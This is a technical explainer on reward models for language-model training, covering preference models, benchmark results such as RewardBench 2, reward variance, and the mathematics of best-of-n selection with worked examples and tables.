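No fourth point on the circle can beat all three of the others. Adding dimensions helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle for which no answer can beat every member. They therefore add an ordinary score to the cyclic term, so that a clearly better answer can win on its score alone. With Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, this combination improved results on the RewardBench 2 test by 1.23 per cent. This small gain suggests that cycles are not the main source of error on that test.

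Cycles also make it unclear what the policy should learn, because no answer in a cycle is best. Huang and colleagues train the policy towards an equilibrium of a game against itself, which for P, Q and R would mean giving each answer a third of the time. Standard PPO cannot use their preference function directly because it needs one reward per answer.

Models that can represent intransitive preferences are harder to fit than the Bradley-Terry model. When the scores can vary freely, the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can represent intransitive preferences. Computing the scores with a neural network removes the guarantee of concavity anyway, so this matters more for small statistical models than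 for language models.

### One scale for everyone

F has no input that identifies the labeller. Suppose that half of the labellers prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one 90 per cent of the time, and the other half prefer the gentle one just as strongly. Across all labellers, each answer is preferred 50 per cent of the time, so both get the same score. They would also get the same score if no labeller had a preference, so a developer could not tell from the scores whether the labellers disagreed or were indifferent.

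*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. On a five-point scale, this can distinguish a disputed answer, with half its probability on 1 and half on 5, from a mediocre one, with all its probability on 3. The probabilities come from the language model's ordinary output layer. The predicted chance that y beats y' is the chance that a rating drawn for y is higher than one drawn for y'. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which ratings are continuous and every answer's distribution has the same fixed bell-like shape, shifted up or down.

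A function that can represent a dispute may still not learn to do so. Labellers choose the disputed answer over the mediocre one 50 per cent of the time, the same rate as for two mediocre answers. The training objective also pushes the winner's probability towards the top of the scale and the loser's towards the bottom. To learn who disagrees with whom, developers would need to keep labellers' identities or collect several judgments of the same answers.

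The same work compares the method with other designs on four tests. These include PPE, which has one part for agreement with human votes and another for preferring correct answers, and RMB, a broad test of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Function | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Reads both answers, 27B | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
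| Writes a judgment, 27B | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Probabilistic ratings, 32B | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |

Probabilistic ratings have the best mean, but the scalar head scores higher on both parts of PPE, including the part based on human votes. Probabilistic ratings lead overall only because of their results on RewardBench and RMB. The first three rows are DeepSeek's figures, and the fourth uses a different, larger base model, so the table cannot show how much the rating scale contributed.

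The ratings help with the missing zero point. A second version uses labels of good, normal or bad to confine each answer's probability to the matching part of the scale. This is intended to make a score mean the same thing on every prompt. With this change, the mean accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter function fell only from 74.2 to 73.9.

People also apply different standards to different requests. The scoring function in *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each of several objectives matters for the prompt, so safety can count for more when someone asks about poisons. These weights depend only on the prompt, so they are the same for two labellers who disagree about it.

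### Labels that are not independent

Pairs taken from a ranking are not independent, but the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the choices as if they were. Once a labeller has put C above B and B above A, the choice of C over A follows. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, whereas independent comparisons of their 36 pairs could come out in about 69 billion ways. In the running example, treating the three pairs as independent assigns about 13 per cent of the probability to cycles, which no ranking can contain.

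Averaging the loss over each prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues did, reduces the weight of the repeated evidence. Another option is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer. For the ranking C, B, A, it multiplies the probability of choosing C from all three answers by the probability of then choosing B over A:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^0 + e^1 + e^2} \times \frac{e^1}{e^0 + e^1} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$$

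With two answers this is the same as Bradley-Terry. Lambert names the Starling models as a well-known early use.

Labels from the same person can also have correlated errors. If one labeller always favours longer answers, a thousand of their labels will all share that bias, and neither of these methods will detect it. The practical defence is to check each labeller individually during collection.

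### Writing a judgment before scoring

A scalar head computes its score in a single forward pass, which may not be enough to find a mistake in a proof. Generative reward models write an assessment, then give a score or pick a winner in words. Some are ordinary language models prompted to judge, while others are trained for the task. Wang and colleagues tried to train one with reinforcement learning. They failed when they started from the chat model that had worked for their scalar head, and succeeded only when they started from a model already trained to reason before answering.

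In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) make an unusually fair comparison, because all of their scoring functions use the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same 43,201 training examples. Their own design, LatentRM, combines the two approaches. One model writes criteria and an assessment of each answer, and a second model with a scalar head reads this text and scores the answers. The scalar head is trained on the human rankings, and the first model is rewarded when its text makes the correct ranking more probable.

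The results below are values of Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For datasets with two answers per prompt and no ties, a tau of 0.60 means 80 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

| Test data | Scalar head | Written score | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 0.649 | 0.586 | 0.662 |
| Mathematics | 0.606 | 0.541 | 0.685 |
| Science and code | 0.600 | 0.470 | 0.712 |
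| Safety | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.850 |
| Adversarial pairs | 0.807 | 0.702 | 0.887 |
| All | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.712 |

The plain scalar head beat the written scores on every kind of data. It did so even though Lee and colleagues had removed the 40 per cent of examples that simple text features predicted most easily, which should have hurt a function that relies on superficial cues. The written scores were probably weak because a number with one decimal place cannot express small differences or degrees of confidence. The written assessment became useful once a scalar head turned it into a number. Compared with the plain scalar head, LatentRM gained most on science and code, followed by adversarial pairs and mathematics. It gained little on general requests and did worse on safety.

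Other work claims an advantage for purely generative models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its eight-billion-parameter model averaged 81.5 on RewardBench and RM-Bench, the latter a test with subtle errors and misleading differences in style. The best scalar function in its table averaged 80.6. But the table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer scalar function built on a Qwen3 model of the same size. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists that function at 93.7 and 82.6 on the same two tests, an average of 88.2. This removes the evidence that the generative model had overtaken scalar functions, but it doesn't prove that scalar heads are better, because the two models learned from different data.

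Writing out a judgment is also slow. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens per judgment during training, and the model has to run once for each token. A scalar head needs one run to score the whole answer, which saves a lot of computation when a system scores many answers to every prompt.

The written reasons can be useful to a developer who wants to know why an answer lost, but they may not be the real basis for the verdict. Chen and colleagues tested this on human evaluations from HelpSteer3. When they trained a model only on whether it picked the right winner, its accuracy rose from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, but its accuracy on the individual criteria it used to explain its choices fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. They then added guidance from reference criteria and a reward for agreeing with a separate model that judged one criterion at a time without seeing the final verdict. Accuracy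 rose to 76.7 per cent on the winner and 65.8 per cent on individual criteria, so about a third of the judgments on criteria were still wrong.

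## Testing the scoring function before relying on it

A scoring function returns a number for any answer, including kinds that no labeller judged, so developers test it before using it to select answers or train a model. The first test uses comparisons they kept out of the training data.

### Accuracy and its ceiling

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the function gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. The test prompts should not appear in the function's training data, because one answer can appear in several comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues held back about 5 per cent of their Reddit posts for this purpose.

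Even a perfect scoring function matches well below 100 per cent of human judgments, because people disagree with each other. In the running example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 fit people's preferences exactly but match only 78 per cent of judgments, averaged over the three pairs. Two labellers judging the same pairs would agree only 67 per cent of the time. The function does better than a second labeller because it always gives the higher score to the option most people prefer, while an individual labeller sometimes prefers the other one.

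In practice developers can measure agreement but not the ceiling. If two labellers drawn from the same pool agree on a share a of the pairs, the best possible accuracy lies between a and

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Stiennon and colleagues trained their scoring functions only on Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The function with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers 66.5 per cent of the time and the one with 1.3 billion 62.4 per cent, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9 per cent of the time. Given that last figure, the highest agreement any function could reach was between 67 and 79 per cent. It was 67 per cent if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, and 79 per cent if every pair was equally hard. The larger function agreed with labellers almost as often as they agreed with each other, but it may still have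 had 12 points to gain.

To find out what raises accuracy, they trained scoring functions of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model's size raises accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons, though neither trend can continue past the accuracy ceiling.

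Detecting gains this small takes a large test set. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy near 70 per cent, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain from doubling the data. Testing both functions on the same pairs removes some of this noise.

### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score. A scoring function is calibrated if people choose the higher-scored answer as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the gap between the two scores. Developers can check this by grouping the test pairs by gap and comparing the predicted and actual rates in each group.

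Suppose a function doubles the scores of A, B and C to 0, 2 and 4. Its accuracy is still 78 per cent, but it is overconfident. Its average loss on new judgments is 0.611, compared with 0.511 for the calibrated scores, so a developer can detect the problem by tracking the loss as well as the accuracy. Overfitting often causes this kind of error. Dividing all scores by a constant fixes it if the gaps between scores are too wide by the same factor everywhere, but not if the function is overconfident about poetry and underconfident about code.

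Dividing every score by the same positive constant doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. In PPO training, however, doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving the KL weight β.

### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

Held-out pairs usually come from the same mix of sources as the training pairs, but in use the function scores answers from one particular policy. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their own trained policies, the scoring functions matched labellers' preferences only about 62 per cent of the time. People also found these pairs the hardest to judge. ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from about 57 per cent on the supervised models' summaries to about 50 per cent on these pairs, no better than guessing.

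A scoring function can rank outside answers well and still rank the policy's own answers poorly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five functions on different mixtures of answers from their policy and answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset. Another scoring model, ArmoRM, stood in for the human judges. The function trained only on UltraFeedback answers ranked 76.2 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7 per cent of pairs from the policy. The function trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63.0 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0 per cent of policy pairs correctly. A developer who tested all five on the public data alone would have chosen the one that ranked the policy's answers least accurately.

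### Probes for shortcuts

A scoring function can be fairly accurate because it has learned a feature that tends to accompany good answers, such as length. Researchers look for these shortcuts by building pairs in which relying on the shortcut would select the worse answer.

Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then had other people compare the two versions. People preferred the edited version 84.1 per cent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter scoring function rated it higher 82.8 per cent of the time. When the edit also shortened the summary, the rate fell by about 8 points for people, to 76.4 per cent, and by about 20 points for the function, to 62.6 per cent. The human comparison makes the test convincing, because without it the function's lower rate could simply have meant that the shortening edits were poor.

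They also swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries. For example, a man who had left his girlfriend became a man whose girlfriend had left him. The two versions use nearly the same words, but the larger function scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time and the smaller one did so 92.9 per cent of the time, so both were sensitive to who had done what.

RM-Bench applies the idea to style. In its easy pairs the better answer is more elaborately written and formatted, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the worse answer is more elaborate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprints results for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a 27-billion-parameter function that chose the better answer in 88.9 per cent of easy pairs, 71.9 per cent of normal pairs and 42.1 per cent of hard pairs, where guessing would average 50 per cent. The best function in the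 same list scored 97.6, 96.9 and 93.5 per cent, so the weakness is avoidable. But each probe tests only for the shortcut its designers thought of, and a function that passes all of them may still use others.

### How RewardBench 2 works

Developers who want to use a published scoring function can compare candidates on a public benchmark. One risk is that a function's training data included prompts from the benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork, which publishes some of the most widely used functions, removed 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench.

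In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a new test of scoring functions, mostly from unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. They checked that none of its 1,865 prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. For most prompts, the function scores one correct answer and three wrong ones, and passes if it scores the correct one highest.

| Part | Prompts | The correct answer | Best function's score |
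|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | has no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | obeys a rule such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | reaches the right result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | refuses a request that the others carry out | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question asked, not a similar one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | is one of several that are equally right | 81.2 |

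The method for deciding which answer is correct varies by category. Programs check whether answers follow precise instructions, and the researchers checked every mathematics and safety example by hand. For factuality, they kept an example only if GPT-4o and Claude both picked the same answer as accurate, so errors that both models make may remain. These checks don't measure whether a function's scores match the preferences of a particular developer's labellers.

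The ties part comes closest to a test of calibration. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and people have no reason to prefer red to green. A scoring function does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Picking the best of four answers is harder than picking the better of two. A scoring function that ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly would put the right answer first 73 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. This probably explains part of the drop of about 20 points from scores on the original RewardBench. The final score is an unweighted average of the six parts, so the 102 prompts about ties count as much in total as the 495 about focus.

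Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar function with eight billion parameters, has the highest average in the paper, 84.1. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter language model used as a judge, scored 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) again listed the Skywork function at 84.1 and reported 82.3 for a system that grades answers against written rubrics. Malik and colleagues tested general-purpose models from 2025, so their ranking is a poor guide to how well current ones would judge.

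### Predicting best-of-n and PPO results

Malik and colleagues tested 113 scoring functions to see whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each function picked one answer per prompt. The functions' average results had a linear correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The researchers deliberately chose a weak policy because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that it mattered less which one the function picked. The benchmark may therefore predict less for a developer whose policy is already good at the task.

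They then used 17 of the functions to train the same model with PPO. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Scoring functions | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu and made deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
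| 3 built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns average different tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The functions built on Llama have the best results in selection, but training with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The function with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

Malik and colleagues give no correlation for PPO, but their published results imply one of 0.72 across the 17 functions, compared with 0.92 for best-of-16. The PPO figure depends on the three deliberately poor functions. Without them, the correlation is −0.72 for PPO and 0.66 for best-of-16. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to rule out a very bad function, but not to predict which of several decent ones will train the best policy.

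PPO results level off. Nine scoring functions whose benchmark scores span 19 points produced policies within 1.2 points of each other. The results may be this close partly because the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, which leaves out any later decline.

The other reason Malik and colleagues give is lineage. PPO worked well when the function and the policy came from the same fine-tuned family and the function had learned from similar prompts. It did worse when one came from Tulu and the other from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though both descend from the same pretrained model. In a separate experiment, scoring functions slightly favoured answers from the model they were built on. The gap persisted with a smaller KL weight, but the researchers tested only five mismatched functions and one policy, and did not establish why lineage matters so much. They advise developers to apply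 the recipe of a high-scoring function to their own model instead of downloading the function.

The two methods also use the scores differently, which may contribute. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, and only for answers the reference policy already gives, while PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores and keeps moving the policy towards new answers.

### Why the spacing of scores matters

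The distances are the subject of the work by Razin and colleagues. They call the unknown quality that people care about the ground truth reward, written here as R(x,y). For a prompt x and some way D of drawing pairs of answers, accuracy is the probability that the function and the ground truth order a pair the same way:

$$\mathrm{acc}_D(F) = P_{\{y,y'\} \sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(F(x,y) - F(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))\big]$$

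This differs from accuracy on human labels, because a perfect function reaches 100 per cent. Reward variance measures how widely the scores of a policy's own answers are spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[F(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(F(x,y) - F(x,y'))^2\big]$$

An answer counts in proportion to its probability, so a big gap between two answers that the policy hardly ever gives adds almost nothing.

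To see why variance matters for training, take the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each answer and turns these numbers into probabilities. If the policy starts at the reference policy, the KL penalty has no slope there, and the gradient for answer y is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(F(x,y) - \bar F\big)$$

where F̄ is the policy's mean score. If all the likely answers score close to the mean, every push is weak. Added together without regard to sign, the pushes can never exceed the standard deviation of the scores. The objective is then nearly flat, and training barely moves.

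Suppose the original scores of 0, 1 and 2 are the true qualities of A, B and C. A second function ranks the answers the same way but squeezes their scores together on this prompt. A third scores C far above the others but has A and B the wrong way round. Starting from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and so a mean quality of 0.5, one exact gradient step of size 1 and best-of-4 selection give these results:

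| Scores of A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Mean quality after one step | Mean quality with best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.45 | 0.639 | 1.21 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 0.0045 | 0.514 | 1.21 |
| 0.1, 0, 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.547 | 0.70 |

The first two functions make the same selections. In training, however, the first step with the squeezed function improves the policy only a tenth as much as with the first function, and less than a third as much as with the function that misranks A and B. Misranking A and B hurts selection because most sets of four draws contain no C, and the function then picks A whenever it is among the draws.

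### What the theorems establish

Razin and colleagues prove that a low variance slows training for real language model architectures too. The time needed to raise expected reward by any chosen amount is at least a constant times the initial policy's average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the ground truth as well as to the score being optimised, with or without a KL penalty. They show that when the variance is low, the gradient starts small and the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. However, the constant depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights, and this sensitivity could in theory change enough during training to offset the low variance.

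Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, the desired improvement takes arbitrarily long with some perfectly accurate function. With another function that is almost completely inaccurate, it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of some sufficiently good answer. The inaccurate function gives that answer a very high score and may rank all the others backwards, so its accuracy can be as low as 2/N when there are N possible answers. This does not mean that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, the policy improves quickly with some functions and slowly with others, and accurate functions are usually less prone to the later fall in true quality that comes with heavy optimisation.

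A third theorem shows that the best scoring function depends on the policy being trained. Suppose there are two good answers and two scoring functions, each of which gives a high score to a different one of those answers and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often gives the first answer and almost never the second can learn quickly only from the function that favors the first. The reverse is true for a policy that often gives the second answer and almost never the first.

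For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate scoring function is always optimal, whatever its variance. Such a function ranks the n answers in the same order as the ground truth, so the answer it scores highest is also the best of them. The result covers only perfect functions, and imperfect functions with equal accuracy can perform differently. For example, a function that swaps A and B and one that swaps B and C both get two of the three pairs right, but with best-of-4 the first gives a mean quality of 0.70 and the second 0.98.

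### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the five functions described earlier. They added a sixth function by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They first put all the functions' scores on the same overall scale, because multiplying scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100.

The average reward variance was 0.630 for the function trained only on the policy's answers and 0.314 for the one trained only on UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, the ground truth in this experiment, had a variance of 0.256, and its squeezed version had 0.111. As the theory predicts, the squeezed version raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than less accurate functions did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned functions worked better than training directly on the ground truth.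 With longer training, the ground truth reward leveled off sooner under learned functions and sometimes fell.

| Property of the function | Correlation with rise in training score | Correlation with rise in ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and overall accuracy, averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 |

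These correlations were measured after one epoch and come from only six functions. Some are negative partly because the six include a perfectly accurate function that was designed to train the policy poorly. Among the five learned functions, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so it is impossible to tell from those five which of the two helped. The evidence that variance itself helps comes from the squeezed function and the comparison with the ground truth.

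A second experiment used four published scoring functions to train several Pythia and Llama models. The best function differed between models. The function with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in the ground truth as well.

This work simplifies ordinary RLHF in several ways. The second and third theorems assume the simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, and all three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The experiments used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less computation than PPO, and no human judged the results. Malik and colleagues did use PPO, but they did not measure reward variance, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the explanation.

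Razin and colleagues also don't offer a reliable way to raise the variance. They tried multiplying the scores, but the pattern of results stayed the same. When the true gradient is small, random noise from sampling can dominate the estimate, and multiplying the scores enlarges the noise along with the gradient. They suggest training the scoring function to leave wider margins between answers, but have not tested this.

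### What to check for each use

The most useful test for best-of-n copies the intended use. A developer can sample n answers per prompt from the actual reference policy, select the one with the highest score, and ask people to compare it with a random one of the n. The prompts should resemble those that users will send. Sampling from the actual policy helps because an ordering error matters more if it affects answers that the policy gives often. RewardBench 2 scores are a reasonable way to narrow down the candidate scoring functions before this test. Probes for length and style are worth running at the largest n planned, because a larger n makes it more likely that an answer will score highly because of its length or style rather than its quality. Calibration matters only if the developer also wants to use the scores as probabilities, for example to decide when a second answer is clearly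 better than the first.

For PPO, the developer should start with a function built on the policy's own model family and trained on similar prompts, then measure its accuracy on pairs of the policy's answers. Reward variance is easy to add and needs no labels. The developer can sample perhaps ten answers to each of several hundred training prompts, score them with every candidate function, and put the scores on a common scale before computing the variance. No study has established a minimum variance, so the figure is useful only for comparing candidates, and a high value does not make up for poor accuracy. The developer should also check calibration before reusing a KL weight from an earlier project. All of these results describe the policy before training, so the developer should repeat the accuracy test and the probes on answers from later checkpoints.

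## Selecting outputs with best-of-n

The simplest use of a tested scoring function is to sample several answers and return the one it scores highest. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited what it found. The largest model wrote 64 answers to each question, and OpenAI kept the one with the highest score. People preferred these answers to those the same model gave without selection 68 per cent of the time.

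### Choosing the settings

The main setting is n, the number of answers drawn independently from the reference policy for each prompt. Nakano and colleagues used larger values of n with larger models (best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion) because these combinations made efficient use of computation. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical range of 4 to 128. A larger n also makes errors in F more likely to determine which answer is selected, which limits n separately from computation.

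The sampling temperature controls how much the draws vary. Before drawing each token, the model divides its raw scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely ones. At a temperature of zero, all n answers are the same, so there is nothing to select. At a very high temperature, the answers vary but many are incoherent. Nakano and colleagues settled on 0.8 after human evaluations. In the running example, treating each answer as a single token, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the probability of C from 0.1 to 0.022, and the chance that four draws include C falls from 34 to 8 per cent.

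Two different answers rarely get the same score from a scalar head, but ties are common when a judge writes a rounded score. The system can return whichever tied answer it drew first. This is equivalent to choosing at random, because the draws are independent and their order carries no information. Breaking ties by length would add an unintended preference for shorter or longer answers.

Since no answer depends on another, the system can generate all n in parallel and then score them in one batch.

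### Why only the order of the scores matters

Best-of-n selects the same answer after any change to the scores that keeps their order. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, conclude that squared error is a poor measure of a scoring function for this use, since doubling every score changes the squared error but not the selection. They instead propose using the probability that F and the true quality disagree about which of two answers from the reference policy is better.

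This measure explains why, in the running example, swapping A and B in the ranking harms best-of-4 more than swapping B and C. Two draws from the reference policy are an A and a B with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36, and a B and a C with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06. A function that swaps A and B is therefore wrong on six times as many pairs drawn from the reference policy as one that swaps B and C.

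The size of the scores matters again when a developer averages two scoring functions before selecting, or stops sampling once a score passes a threshold.

### The distribution of the selected answer

Best-of-n turns the reference policy into a new policy, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its probabilities exactly. Let P≤(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and P<(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability P≤(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which every draw scores below y leaves the probability that y itself wins:

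$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = P_{\le}(y)^n - P_{<}(y)^n$$

The formula assumes that no two different answers share a score. With n = 4 in the running example, it gives probabilities of 0.6⁴ = 0.130 for A, 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.527 for B and 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 for C. The mean score rises from 0.5 to 1.214. The three answers contribute −0.199, 0.296 and 0.425 to the KL divergence, which totals 0.522 nats.

| n | A | B | C | Mean score | Win rate judged by F | n/(n+1) | KL (nats) | ln n − (n−1)/n |
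|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.450 | 0.190 | 0.830 | 62.6% | 66.7% | 0.121 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 1.214 | 76.0% | 80.0% | 0.522 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.814 | 91.3% | 94.1% | 1.617 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.999 | 95.0% | 98.5% | 2.292 | 3.175 |

As n grows, B becomes more likely at first, then less likely as C is selected more often. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At n = 4, C is 3.44 times as likely.

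### Win rate and KL divergence

The formulas n/(n+1) and ln n − (n−1)/n in the table are exact when ties never occur. The first is the probability that F scores a best-of-n answer higher than a single ordinary answer from the reference policy. The comparison involves n + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to score highest. The ordinary answer scores highest with probability 1/(n+1), so the best-of-n answer wins with probability n/(n+1).

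For the KL divergence, replace each answer by its rank u among the reference policy's answers, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. An ordinary draw has a rank spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has rank u or lower with probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, describe this as a reweighting of the reference policy. With n = 4, the median answer becomes half as likely, the very best answer four times as likely, and everything above about the 63rd percentile gains. Averaging the logarithm of the weight over the selected answers gives

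$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of ln u for the highest of n draws is −1/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a language model can produce the same answer twice. In the running example, ranks from 0 to 0.6 stand for A, from 0.6 to 0.9 for B, and from 0.9 to 1 for C. When four draws are all A, the procedure still picks the one with the highest rank. The formula counts this shift in rank as divergence, although the user gets A whichever draw is picked. Merging ranks into answers can only reduce the divergence, so the true value cannot exceed the one the formula gives.

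The formula's error can grow without limit. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n grows, the selected answer is almost always the better one, so the true divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising. The win rate approaches 75 per cent, because half of the model's ordinary answers are equally good and each tie counts as half a win.

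For long answers the formula is usually accurate. If no answer has a probability above δ, it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ at one in a million and n = 100, that is 0.02 nats. A prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" has few likely answers, and Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose there even at an n of about 20. They offer an estimate that depends on ε, the probability of the returned answer under the reference policy:

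$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big] + \big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big]\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

At n = 4 in the running example, this estimate averages 0.590 nats, compared with a true value of 0.522 and a bound of 0.636. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture that the average never falls below the true value, but they do not prove it.

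Gui and colleagues found that, without ties, the best possible policy with the same KL divergence has a win rate less than one percentage point higher than that of best-of-n. The difference is largest at n = 2. They also found that measured KL divergence was a poor guide to changes people would notice, such as the length of answers.

All of these win rates are based on F's scores, and people prefer the best-of-n answer less often than these rates suggest. Even if the scores in the running example are exactly right, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose the best-of-4 answer over an ordinary one only 65 per cent of the time, while F would score it higher 76 per cent of the time. For WebGPT's best-of-64, the formula gives a win rate of 98.5 per cent, but the actual rate with human judges was 68 per cent. Part of that difference comes from variation in people's judgments and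 part from errors in the scoring function.

### Diminishing returns

The gain in score depends on how the reference policy's scores are spread. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score rises with n as follows:

| n | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean | Win rate judged by F | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
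| 10 | 1.54 | 90.9% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99.0% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

Going from 1 answer per prompt to 4 raises the expected score by 1.03 standard deviations, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. If the scores for a prompt vary little, even a large n produces little gain.

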